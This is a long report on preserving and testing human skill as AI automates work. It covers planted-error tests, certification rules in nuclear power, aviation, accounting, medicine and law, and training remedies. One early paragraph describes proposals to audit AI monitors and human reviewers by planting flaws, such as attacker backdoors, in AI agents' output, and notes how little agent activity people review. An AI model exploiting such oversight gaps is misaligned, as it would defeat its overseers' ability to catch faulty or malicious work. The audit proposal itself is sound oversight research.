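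Airports already plant errors every day by using X-ray machines that project stored images of weapons onto the scans of passengers' bags. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some screeners may therefore be noticing signs that an image is fake instead of recognizing the weapon.

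Planted errors are more common in a test than real errors are at work. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people catch a smaller share of targets when 2% of bags contain one than when half do, and they look at fewer objects in each bag. A test in which half the cases are faulty would therefore probably overstate how well reviewers do at work.

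*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, in the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the companies' human reviewers. Outside testers have already tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity, so most planted flaws that the monitors missed would probably never reach a person.

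### Other ways to cover an outage

Keeping skilled people in reserve is only one way to manage when an automated checker fails. A software company can often delay a release until its checker is back, or suspend the affected service. A hospital can send scans to another hospital, but it cannot wait when a patient is having a stroke. An organization may need no reserve if one of these options is available before its next important decision.

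Reviewers can also accept more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% with the intermediate one. But someone must then deal with four times as many false alarms, and the benefit is probably smaller than in the simulation.

The calculation assumes that d′ stays the same when reviewers become more suspicious. But in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) found that d′ fell when they told 31 airport screeners to flag bags more readily. The hit rate, measured in z units, rose only about 0.6 times as fast as the formula assumes. If the same were true of the simulated reviewers, detection would rise to about 38% with the best checker and 69% with the intermediate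 one.

A second checker helps if it catches different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate with each added system. A second checker may go down at the same time as the first if both use the same company's model.

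*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows mathematically that combining a person's answer with an AI's can beat the better of the two only if they do not share too many mistakes. Having the person answer first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, helps keep the person's mistakes separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a system where a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. This system also gives people regular practice at judging cases without AI.

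Having two people and an AI decide by majority improves on the AI alone only if the people are accurate enough. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each person is right only 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. With this AI, each person must be right more than 75% of the time for their involvement to help.

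## How do professions test that people can work without AI?

Employers can't rely on human skill as a backup unless someone has measured it. Unaided tests measure what candidates can do without their usual tools, while aided tests measure the results they get with them. US reactor operators and airline pilots have to show unaided competence throughout their careers. Lawyers and accountants usually show it once, before they qualify. Some American doctors keep their specialist certificates by taking open-book tests. Examiners have responded to AI mainly by keeping it out of exams. Tests of whether candidates can catch an AI's mistakes are still mostly proposals.

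### Reactor operators

The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are some of the strictest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep active status, which is a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified colleague before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

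A shift count alone would not establish much, because an operator at a plant that runs smoothly could spend all those hours watching and never take control. The count does show that the operator knows the one plant where the licence is valid, including its present condition. The regulation does not tie the required number of shifts to any measured rate of forgetting.

The regulation therefore also requires operators to pass a comprehensive written examination as part of a training program that lasts at most 24 months and then starts again. Every year, they must pass an operating test in which they carry out a sample of tasks from a fixed list. The list, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes using the console to take the reactor between shutdown and a set power level.

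The standard program also has operators practice 27 specified maneuvers and failures, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. The yearly ones include startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The others include the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, which governs the rate of the chain reaction. Plants may use a simulator for events they cannot safely stage, if it behaves like the real plant and has a similar control room. The rules require practice that ordinary work is not expected to provide, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended in 1983.

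The rules for nuclear plant operators still leave gaps. Senior operators get credit for directing others at the controls, so they can meet the practice requirement without using the controls themselves. The list of failures to practice includes only those that someone has foreseen. Employers write and give most of the tests, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves each program and may examine operators directly. A plant can also replace the list with a program based on its own analysis of the job, if the Commission agrees.

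Plants must keep each operator's test papers and answers until the licence is renewed, which can be six years later. They therefore already have repeated test results for the same people, the kind of data Gan and Gan would need to estimate how fast skill fades.

Part 53 of the same regulations, a separate framework, sets no minimum number of shifts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant writes its own plan for keeping operators proficient, and the Commission approves it. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails or misses it comes off duty until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake. *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* lets "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which presumably depend less on their operators in an accident,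 propose how often to hold examinations.

Flexible rules make sense if the operators of such a plant have little to do in an emergency. But these operators will get the least practice from their ordinary work, and Bainbridge thought that such people might need the most training. The outcome depends on how strictly the Commission reviews each plan.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* allows them to do all of these in an approved simulator. According to *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* in *Flying*, a magazine for pilots, relief pilots on international routes have always done this routinely.

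The rule does not mention the autopilot, so a pilot who lets it fly until shortly before touchdown, three times in three months, has complied. Charter and commuter airlines have a slightly stricter rule for captains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* counts only takeoffs and landings that the captain made as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls", a phrase that is not in the first rule. Neither rule covers navigating without the computer or working out which instrument is wrong, the tasks that Casner's 747 pilots did badly.

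The rule is much stricter for an airline pilot who has let the 90 days lapse. A check pilot must watch the three takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing after an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline is allowed to land in. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, and can require more maneuvers first. The recency rule doesn't require this test for pilots who stay just inside the limit, though airlines also check all their pilots regularly.

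| Rule | What compliance shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor shifts each quarter | Familiarity with this plant and its present state | Whether the operator ever took control |
| Yearly reactor operating test | Ability to handle a sample of known tasks and failures | Unforeseen failures, and skill between tests |
| Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Recent experience in this type of aircraft | Hand-flying before the last moments, navigation and diagnosis |
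| Supervised landings after a lapse | Handling of an engine failure and a difficult approach | Everything that happens in cruise |

Passing a well-designed unaided test does not guarantee strong unaided skills. The weakest pilots in Ebbatson's study had all just passed their annual check, though his exercise was harder than ordinary flying. A pass shows only that a pilot is acceptable, so an employer that wants to know whether its staff are getting worse also needs their scores.

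### Accountants return to the exam hall

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body based in London, has more than 500,000 students worldwide, according to The Accountant. During the Covid pandemic, it began letting candidates take exams at home under remote supervision. It stopped selling most remote places for its on-demand exams on November 4, 2025, and moved its scheduled exams back to exam centers from March 2026. Countries without a center are exempt.

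ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* refer to concerns about security "as technology evolves" and do not mention AI. But City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, as telling the *Financial Times* that the sophistication of cheating systems was outpacing the safeguards, and that technology, led by AI tools, had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

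The first results after the change show no sign that cheating had inflated pass rates. ACCA (2026) counted 103,785 exams in the March sitting. PQ Magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026) reported that most pass rates held steady. One basic paper reached 45%, its highest rate since 2010, and the basic audit paper slipped to 43%, its lowest since December 2023. But this is weak evidence, because ACCA says that the vast majority of students already took their exams at a center. Suppose a tenth of candidates had sat at home, half of them had passed, and half of those passes were fraudulent. Ending the fraud would lower the overall pass rate by only 2.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from the usual variation between sittings.

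ACCA is also putting more AI into the training. Its redesigned qualification, which starts in September 2027, will cover AI and technology throughout and include an optional data science exam and a compulsory technology module. Graduates with relevant degrees may be able to skip every exam below the final level, but they will still have to take the technology module, because ACCA considers it critical that all students learn this new material.

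Exemptions limit what secure exam halls can achieve. When graduates skip the early papers, only their universities have tested them on that material, partly through coursework that students may have written with AI. Someone who had learned almost nothing would still fail ACCA's final exams, but those exams don't retest every basic topic.

Trainees must also complete 36 months of supervised work, and ACCA plans to let online modules with simulated experience replace up to six of those months. The modules will not count toward an audit qualification or a certificate to practice. Supervised work is the part of the qualification most exposed to AI, because keeping AI out of the exam hall does not stop a trainee from spending three years in an accounting firm while software does the reconciliations.

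### Doctors and lawyers

The United States Medical Licensing Examination is mostly an unaided test of knowledge. Candidates sit it at supervised test centers without notes, phones or reference books, so examiners do not need a separate rule against chatbots. The examination once included a practical test in which candidates examined actors playing patients, but the organizations that run it permanently ended that test in January 2021. Medical schools and hospitals decide how students prepare, and few of the trainees in the survey mentioned earlier had received any formal instruction in AI.

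The rules are looser once doctors have qualified as specialists. Since 2022, doctors certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine have been able to keep their certificates by answering 30 questions a quarter on their own computers instead of sitting a long exam every ten years. They have about four minutes per question and may look things up but not ask another person.

Doctors taking an open-book exam used to have to find the right page and work out whether it applied to the patient in the question. A chatbot can do both. Like a reference work, it is not a person, but it answers the question as a consultant would, so a rule that bans only help from other people doesn't settle whether a doctor may use one. Even a clear ban would be hard to enforce, for the same reason that ACCA gave up on most home exams.

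Law uses a compromise between the two models. The National Conference of Bar Examiners designed the NextGen bar exam for a first group of states to give in July 2026. It puts more weight than the old exam on skills such as legal research, writing and advising clients. Candidates take it under supervision and cannot search the internet, but some questions come with statutes, cases or other documents to work from. Examiners can see how well candidates use sources without a tool doing the reasoning for them.

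Candidates get the same documents, and the examiners know what is in them. Neither would be true if everyone brought their own chatbot. The format could also accommodate AI if examiners included an AI-drafted memo that cites a case incorrectly and asked the candidate to advise the client.

### What the two kinds of score mean

Testing specialists call a score valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Critics argue that unaided exams test people under conditions that no longer exist at work. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports a university provost's view that going back to such exams would test students' skills poorly. This is a fair objection to an exam that rewards memorizing drug doses, which doctors can quickly look up and check. It is weaker for diagnosis, where an error may look just like a correct answer.

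Even without AI, a multiple-choice exam gives candidates help that a patient would not, because it lists the right answer among wrong ones. In *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article on medical training, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) warn that learners who do well with familiar cues do worse when the cues are missing or misleading. They want exams to balance recognizing information with generating it, and to assess trainees' reasoning as well as their conclusions. An unaided exam made entirely of multiple-choice questions could therefore overstate what a doctor can do alone.

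The main objection to an aided exam is that it may measure the AI's ability instead of the candidate's. In the trial of written cases described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and doctors who could consult it scored 76%. If those cases were an aided exam with a pass mark of 85%, someone with no medical training could pass by copying the model's answers, while the average doctor using it would fail. Such an exam would reward deferring to the model, which is dangerous whenever the model is wrong. Aided scores also bunch together, as they did for Recchia's freelancers, so they don't show clearly which candidates know more.

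A certificate earned with AI assistance also goes out of date when the tool changes. A pass in 2026 shows what someone could do with that year's model, which their employer may replace within months. Examiners would have to decide whether to give every candidate the same system or let candidates bring whatever they can afford.

The case for testing people with AI is still strong where AI is part of the job. An unaided exam cannot show whether a doctor asks an AI system useful questions or notices when its answer doesn't fit the patient. People can also know the right answer and abandon it, as some of the breast-imaging residents did.

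I think the dispute is partly about which job the certificate is for. People who have to take over when the AI fails need unaided skill, which an unaided exam measures fairly directly. People who check the AI's work need that skill too, but they must also be willing to act on it when the AI confidently recommends something else. Neither a closed-book exam nor an open-book exam with a reliable AI tests that willingness.

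### Two examinations instead of one

*AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) proposes that dental schools test students' unaided competence before they work with AI. It adapts a three-phase plan that Ke and colleagues published for medicine the same year. In the first phase, students would learn to read X-rays, diagnose and plan treatment without having AI do the reasoning. Examiners would test them through written papers, oral exams and practical tasks, all without AI. Students would then use AI with guidance, and later under supervision, but would still take some unaided tests so that schools could check their underlying skill.

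Quinn argues that if a school lets students progress when their performance depends on having AI, the program itself may be producing graduates who never learned the skill. El Tarhouny and Farghaly similarly want training to produce clinicians who can work well both with and without AI. Both articles are arguments, and neither reports a trial of the exams it recommends. El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that systematic evidence of deskilling in healthcare is limited.

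Quinn also wants schools to assess whether students can judge a particular AI answer against clinical evidence and their own reasoning. Examiners could do this by planting errors, as airports do when they test screeners with images of weapons. Such an exam is difficult to score. Suppose it has 100 cases, each with an AI recommendation, and 20 recommendations are wrong. A strong candidate knows the right answer in 80% of cases and a weak one in 50%. Both accept the AI's answer when they do not know.

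| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | 80% | 50% |
| Score on all 100 cases with the AI | 96% | 90% |
| Score on the 20 cases where the AI is wrong | 80% | 50% |

The candidates' total scores with the AI are nearly the same, so the examiner has to score the 20 faulty cases separately. With only 20 such cases and a pass mark of 65%, the weak candidate would still pass about 13% of the time by luck. With 60 faulty cases, that falls to between 1% and 2%. The examiner would also have to count how often candidates reject good recommendations, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get full marks for catching errors.

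In real work, the AI might be wrong much less than 20% of the time, and people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, an exam would need 400 cases to include 20 faulty ones, which would take nearly 27 hours at four minutes each. That is too long for one sitting, but a doctor who answered 30 questions a quarter would finish in a little over three years. The quarterly tests that are hardest to protect from AI might therefore be the best place to examine how doctors use it, if the board supplied the AI's recommendation with each question.

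Two sets of exams would cost more than one, and candidates or their employers would probably pay. Professions could limit the cost by testing unaided skill only on tasks where errors are hard to see and the skill is slow to rebuild.

### Testing again during a career

A single exam at the start of a career can show that someone acquired a skill, but not that they still have it. Lawyers in the United States generally never retake the bar exam in the state that licensed them, and the accounting body ACCA does not make its members retake its exams. Both professions rely on continuing education, which more often records attendance than tests ability. The lack of retesting mattered less when ordinary work kept people in practice.

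How often to retest depends on how fast the skill fades and how far above the standard people start. Suppose an accountant qualifies with 20% more skill than the standard requires, then does no unaided work and loses 10% of her remaining skill each year. She would fall below the standard after about 21 months. At a 5% loss it would take about three and a half years, and at 15% a little over one. At any of these rates, a yearly test would catch her within a year of falling below the standard. With a test every ten years, at the 10% rate, she would be below it for more than eight years before the next test. These rates are invented, and people who still do some of the work themselves would lose less.

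Candidates also prepare for tests they know are coming. A doctor who studies hard for a month before an exam every ten years may perform better on it than in her ordinary work. Short, frequent tests reduce this problem. Occasionally switching off the AI for a sample of real cases would also help, provided a colleague or the AI checked the answers before anyone acted on them.

The reactor rules are a useful model because they require accelerated training for operators whose evaluations clearly show they need it. Retesting professionals without retraining them would only document their decline, and they would have good reason to resist. Veteran doctors in particular might see a retest without AI as a threat to their livelihoods, especially if their hospital had told them to use it.

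### Do examination scores predict practice?

The best evidence comes from medicine. In a *JAMA* study published in 2024, Gray and colleagues followed nearly 7,000 newly trained American hospital doctors and the older patients they treated. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam were about 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, a difference of roughly three deaths per 1,000 admissions. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict deaths.

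Other studies link doctors' exam scores to their later performance. Norcini and colleagues reported in 2014 that, among foreign-trained doctors who treated heart patients in Pennsylvania, each extra point on the licensing exam's test of clinical knowledge was associated with about 0.2% lower mortality. Tamblyn and colleagues found in 2007 that Canadian doctors who scored poorly on communication in a practical exam later drew more complaints to their regulators. A written paper can't test communication in this way, which suggests that the United States lost useful information when it dropped its practical test.

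These studies show only an association, since researchers can't assign exam scores at random. Doctors with high scores may get jobs at better hospitals, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. People who fail badly never treat patients, so the studies include only those who passed. This probably makes the exams look less predictive than they are.

The evidence for lawyers is thinner. Researchers have looked at whether bar results predict later discipline, but discipline is rare and often concerns dishonesty or neglected clients, so it is a poor measure of how well a lawyer reads a contract.

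The medical studies all examined doctors who qualified before chatbots, so they show that unaided scores predict how well people do when they work largely unaided. Whether the same scores predict how well people supervise AI is unknown. The closest results suggest they would, at least in part, since most of the errors that got past the doctors in Chanda's study came from a lack of knowledge, which an unaided exam would have revealed. But if high scores help mainly when the AI is wrong, as experience did in Dratsch's study, a hospital with a good AI system could wrongly conclude that the exam no longer matters.

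## What training could replace the practice that AI takes away?

Retesting can show that people have lost a skill or never learned it, but someone then has to teach them. Educators and employers have suggested simulated cases, rules about when a learner may see the AI's answer, periods of work without AI, and new ways to pay for training. For most of these, nobody has yet measured what people can do afterwards without AI.

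| Remedy | Evidence on later unaided skill | Main cost, and who would probably bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with deliberate practice | Good for hands-on medical procedures, little for judgment | Instructors and equipment; schools and employers |
| Hints in place of answers | One large school trial, in which students learned about as much as without AI | Preparing solutions and hints; schools |
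| Learner answers before seeing the AI's answer | Mostly indirect, and one discouraging experiment | Slower work; employers |
| Supervisors question trainees about their use of AI | Proposed only | Senior staff's time; hospitals and firms |
| No AI until the learner reaches a standard | Proposed only | Lower output from beginners; employers |
| AI-free days and rotations | Some use, no reported results | Lost output; employers, and sometimes patients |
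| Residencies for office work | Proposed only | Salaries and mentors; firms, through a fund |

### Simulation with deliberate practice

In this method, a learner repeats a well-defined task at a suitable level of difficulty and gets feedback on every attempt. She moves on only after reaching a set standard, so slower learners take longer but finish with the same minimum skill. The method doesn't need routine work, which makes it an obvious substitute where AI has taken over that work.

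*Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results than Traditional Clinical Education?* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) combined 14 studies with 633 learners, mostly residents and medical students. Simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical education in every study. The overall effect was a correlation of 0.71 (interval 0.65 to 0.76), equivalent to a gap of about two standard deviations between the groups.

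That is a very large effect for any kind of teaching, and the designs explain some of it. Four of the studies, with 202 of the learners, had no comparison group in ordinary training and only compared scores before and after. Six tested people on a simulated procedure or emergency, which favors anyone who has just practiced on one. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on “Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance in Spinal Anesthesia”*, pointed out that half of the learners in a later trial got the usual curriculum and half got the same curriculum plus deliberate practice, so the trial mostly showed that more good teaching works better than less. Still, one of the 14 studies scored real gallbladder operations and another used hospital records of real resuscitations, so at least some of the skill carries over to patients.

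The larger difficulty is that the learners were not practicing the skills that people who oversee AI mostly need. Ten of the 14 studies taught procedures such as keyhole surgery and inserting catheters, and the other four taught resuscitation or examining the heart. McGaghie and colleagues say that their results do not cover medical decision-making, judgment under pressure or awareness of the situation, and that it is unknown whether deliberate practice suits those skills.

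*The Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Versus Patient-Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (2026) describes three studies that compared whole courses with more and less simulation. One found similar licensing pass rates, another found similar competency scores, and the third found better results with more simulation. These findings suggest that nursing schools can replace some time with patients without obvious harm, but not that they could replace all of it.

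Simulated cases may also lack the range of real work. Suppose one contract in 500 contains a certain kind of trap. A junior lawyer who reads 2,000 contracts has a 98% chance of meeting it, while a trainee who reads 100 contracts chosen at random has an 18% chance. A course designer who knows about the trap can show it to every trainee, so a short course may teach known rare problems better than years of ordinary work. But the designer can't include traps nobody has recognized. Cases from real archives, such as closed legal files or code changes that later caused failures, would help because they contain oddities that no designer would think to invent.

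Instructors' time is probably the main expense, and AI may not reduce it much. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence*, a conceptual analysis of radiation oncology and medical physics, predicts that AI will improve teaching more than it reduces teachers' effort. Hospitals and medical schools at least have budgets for teaching, whereas law firms used to get their practice cases free because clients paid for the work.

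### Making the learner answer first

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to keep the AI but delay its answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) proposes an "AI-Off" test for case conferences and operation planning. Trainees would form their own assessment, then see the AI's and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Teachers would judge how well trainees justify their decisions, not whether they agree with the AI.

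Greengrass would build the same order into the software doctors use with patients. Before showing its own list of diagnoses, the system would prompt the doctor to record the possibilities she is considering, the findings that would distinguish between them, and her confidence in the leading one. Later she could compare this record with the final diagnosis and try a similar case with the AI off.

There are good reasons to expect this to work. Attempting an answer teaches more than reading one, and the hint-giving tutor in Turkey, which also asked for students' own work first, removed the loss that the plain chatbot caused. But in the experiment where people checked claims with AI over several weeks, the judgments they made before seeing its help did not improve. One possible reason is that an AI's disagreement is poor feedback, because if the AI is sometimes wrong too, the learner can't tell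 which of them made the mistake. Greengrass's later comparison with the final diagnosis would give better feedback, at least for patients whose diagnosis eventually becomes clear.

Learners can also defeat the system by typing the first thing that comes to mind. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company that sells such a system could lose customers to a competitor whose system answers immediately.

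Greengrass wants doctors to control the records of their own reasoning, and would bar the use of those records in decisions about supervision, credentials or employment. He argues that doctors would otherwise hide their doubts, and the records would lose their value for learning. That seems right, but the ban would also stop employers from using the records to find out whether a particular doctor has lost her skill. Greengrass would let doctors consent to share de-identified measures, which could show how a group is doing, but checking individuals would still take a separate test without AI.

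### Supervising trainees who use AI

Abdulnour and colleagues proposed DEFT-AI, a routine for senior doctors supervising trainees on the ward. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* sets out the steps. The supervisor first asks the trainee for her own reasoning and the questions she put to the AI, then asks for evidence on both sides and whether she read the sources the AI cited. Next they discuss where she and the AI disagreed and which was right. Finally, the supervisor teaches the relevant medicine and advises her on using AI safely. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* is a short lesson that introduces teachers to the method.

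Other educators suggest similar questions. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* would have trainees justify including or excluding each item on an AI's list of diagnoses, and would have supervisors review logs of their conversations with AI. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* tells supervisors to ask what a trainee left out of her question to the AI, and why. These exercises need no new software, but they do need supervisors who have the time and can tell good reasoning from bad. None of these proposals comes with a test of whether trainees later do better alone.

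Tsim and colleagues go further and try to say which tasks a trainee should give to AI at each stage. Their framework, called SCAN, has four categories:

- **Substitute:** the AI does a task that the learner knows nothing about and can't check.
- **Complement:** the learner knows enough to direct the AI and judge what it produces.
- **Aid:** the learner has partial knowledge, does the reasoning herself and uses the AI for support.
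- **Non-negotiable:** a human expert guides the learner, and the AI stays out of it.

Whether a learner should do a task without AI depends on how far she has progressed. When a patient has new chest pain, a second-year student on the first day of an emergency rotation should list the possible diagnoses with an expert's guidance and no AI. A senior resident who has seen hundreds of such patients may use AI for the same list without harming her development.

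The framework is less clear about beginners, who matter most for never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues' example of the Substitute category is a first-week student who has AI list the diagnoses for an unfamiliar case. That student knows as little as the one on the emergency rotation, yet under the framework only the first-week student should use AI. Tsim and colleagues argue that learners should not use AI for tasks where it would harm their development too much, but it is hard to decide which tasks those are.

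Trainees can't be trusted to sort the tasks themselves. In a study Tsim and colleagues cite, 95–98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had handled simulated patients. Supervisors would therefore ask trainees to defend their choice of category and to reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI's output. Tsim and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN has not been tested.

A simpler rule is to withhold AI from everyone at first. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) suggests restricting AI in clinical care until trainees have basic competence, then monitoring their skills. A single rule is easier to enforce, but it holds back people who have already mastered some of the tasks. Schools could instead borrow the standard from deliberate practice and allow AI on each task once the learner can do it unaided. That would work best for tasks with clear right answers, where tests are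 easy to mark.

### Days and rotations without AI

People who already have a skill need chances to use it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that workers regularly do their task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) proposes AI-free exercises and rotations for trainees, and drills with the AI off for practicing doctors, but rejects a blanket ban on AI. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, staff wanted a required amount of work without AI and suggested that younger doctors redo work the AI had done.

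Firms have only begun to replace the lost practice. The website No AI Fridays asks software teams to switch off their coding assistants one day a week. Its author, who signs as chief executive of HTMX, an open-source programming tool, reports having imposed the rule there but gives no results. Lubnina reports in the Russian news article *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* that partners at Boston Consulting Group also recommend days without AI. In the firm's internal survey, nearly 90% of managers blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI's answers, and more than half worried about how junior staff were developing. Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles for its staff, but these seem unlikely to improve their ability to review code.

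"No AI Fridays" argues that if AI makes programmers so much more productive, a team can easily go one day a week without it. But the team gives up a larger share of its output as AI improves. If AI raises a programmer's daily output by 25%, an AI-free Friday reduces her weekly output by 4%. The reduction is 10% if AI doubles her daily output and 16% if AI multiplies it by five. Employers will therefore be most tempted to cancel the practice when their staff are doing the least of the work themselves.

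It is also unclear how much unaided work is enough. Short-haul pilots, who often fly by hand, kept their skills better than long-haul pilots. But the experienced Polish colonoscopists were still doing many examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If they had become less attentive, more unaided examinations might not have helped unless someone also told them what they were missing.

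### When practice costs patients something

AI-free Fridays reduce an employer's output somewhat, but an AI-free hospital rotation could lead to missed diagnoses. At the rates in the Swedish screening trial, a rotation that screened 5,000 women without AI would find about seven fewer cancers than one with AI. Those women would bear the risk of training a doctor who might mostly treat other people.

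Hospitals can often give trainees practice without denying patients the AI's help by delaying the AI instead of removing it. A trainee could read the scan alone and record her opinion, and the AI could check it before anyone reported the result. She could also practice on old scans. Colonoscopy is harder because the doctor has to look while the camera is inside the patient, but a supervisor could watch a second screen showing the AI's boxes and point out anything the trainee missed before she moved on. These arrangements reduce the risk to patients but take more staff time, which a hospital can measure and an insurer or government can pay for. Public money is reasonable because doctors can take the skill to another hospital.

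Some practice will still carry a small risk, as it did before AI. Hospitals should then limit the unaided work to cases where a miss is easy to correct, and tell patients about it.

### Residencies for office work

Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution wants offices to train people as hospitals do. Her article *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* (2026) proposes jobs whose main purpose is learning. Junior lawyers would shadow negotiations, practice courtroom arguments and gradually lead cases, while a mentor discussed their choices with them. Junior consultants would attend client presentations from their first day.

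American taxpayers support hospital training through Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, but Kinder doesn't think they should do the same for law firms. Under her proposal, firms that automate entry-level jobs would pay into a fund for residencies across industries, and foundations could pay for shared curricula. Her precedent is Britain's apprenticeship levy, a modest payroll charge that larger employers can reclaim only by spending it on approved training. A pooled fund also reduces the advantage of poaching trained staff, because rivals pay too. She warns that if nobody else pays for training, young people will have to pay for extra degrees or expensive bootcamps, or get internships through family connections.

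Medical residency is an imperfect model for office training. Hospitals get a lot of useful work from residents because they treat patients. An office resident who mostly watches and rehearses produces much less, so the fund would have to cover most of her salary and her mentor's time. A residency also doesn't guarantee practice, as the surgical residents who lost their part in robotic operations found.

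It would also be hard to decide which firms should pay. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring AI caused, and any single firm could blame remote work or weak demand. A levy on every payroll avoids that argument but rewards firms that replace staff with software, because their payrolls shrink. At a rate of 0.5%, a firm that cut $10 million of junior salaries would pay $50,000 a year less. A levy on revenue or profits would not reward the cut in this way.

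Governments could subsidize training directly, as Singapore does. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* proposes larger tax credits for firms that retrain employees they have laid off, but this would not help graduates who were never hired. Subsidies also pay for training that would have happened anyway. If a firm already takes 100 apprentices and a subsidy of $10,000 each leads it to take 20 more, the government spends $60,000 for each additional apprentice. The government could withhold part of the money until the apprentice passes a test without AI, so that firms couldn't collect it for people who only operate the AI. Firms might then prefer applicants who need little training to pass.

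### What schools should teach first

Schools can require unaided practice more easily than employers because nobody is waiting for a pupil's essay. That is a strong practical argument for teaching basic tasks without AI first, which Brookings' *To prepare young people for the AI workplace, focus on the fundamentals* also favors. Some experimental evidence supports this order too. The plain chatbot in Turkey reduced what students learned, and calculators mostly did no harm in classes that kept practicing written methods. Tsim and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who got no explanation. Their confidence also stopped tracking whether they were right, so students like these aren't ready to supervise an AI's diagnoses.

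Others want learners to start working with AI early. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* argues that trainees can build skill by reviewing and overriding AI suggestions, though the journal grades the article as Level V evidence, or expert opinion. The three Polish doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI provide a little evidence for this view. Students also use AI whether or not anyone teaches them how, and some basic tasks may not be worth keeping in training. Tsim and colleagues repeat the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became common and never learned to operate without it. The example is imperfect because surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery partway through an operation.

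Schools could start both kinds of teaching early if they chose the right tasks for supervising AI. *From authoring to editing* proposes that medical students correct notes that AI has written about a simulated consultation. A student who heard the consultation can catch an invented symptom even if she knows little medicine. Pupils could similarly check an AI's summary of a book they have read. Neither exercise would prepare them to judge a diagnosis or a legal argument. They would first have to learn to produce those themselves.

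AI may also change which basics deserve the most time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that medical schools spend less time on memorizing patterns of disease, which language models are good at matching, and more on how diseases work, so that students can tell whether an AI's suggestion is physically plausible. But an AI's suggestion can be plausible and still wrong. A doctor who knows why pneumonia causes a cough, but has seen few patients with it, may not notice when a patient's cough has another cause.
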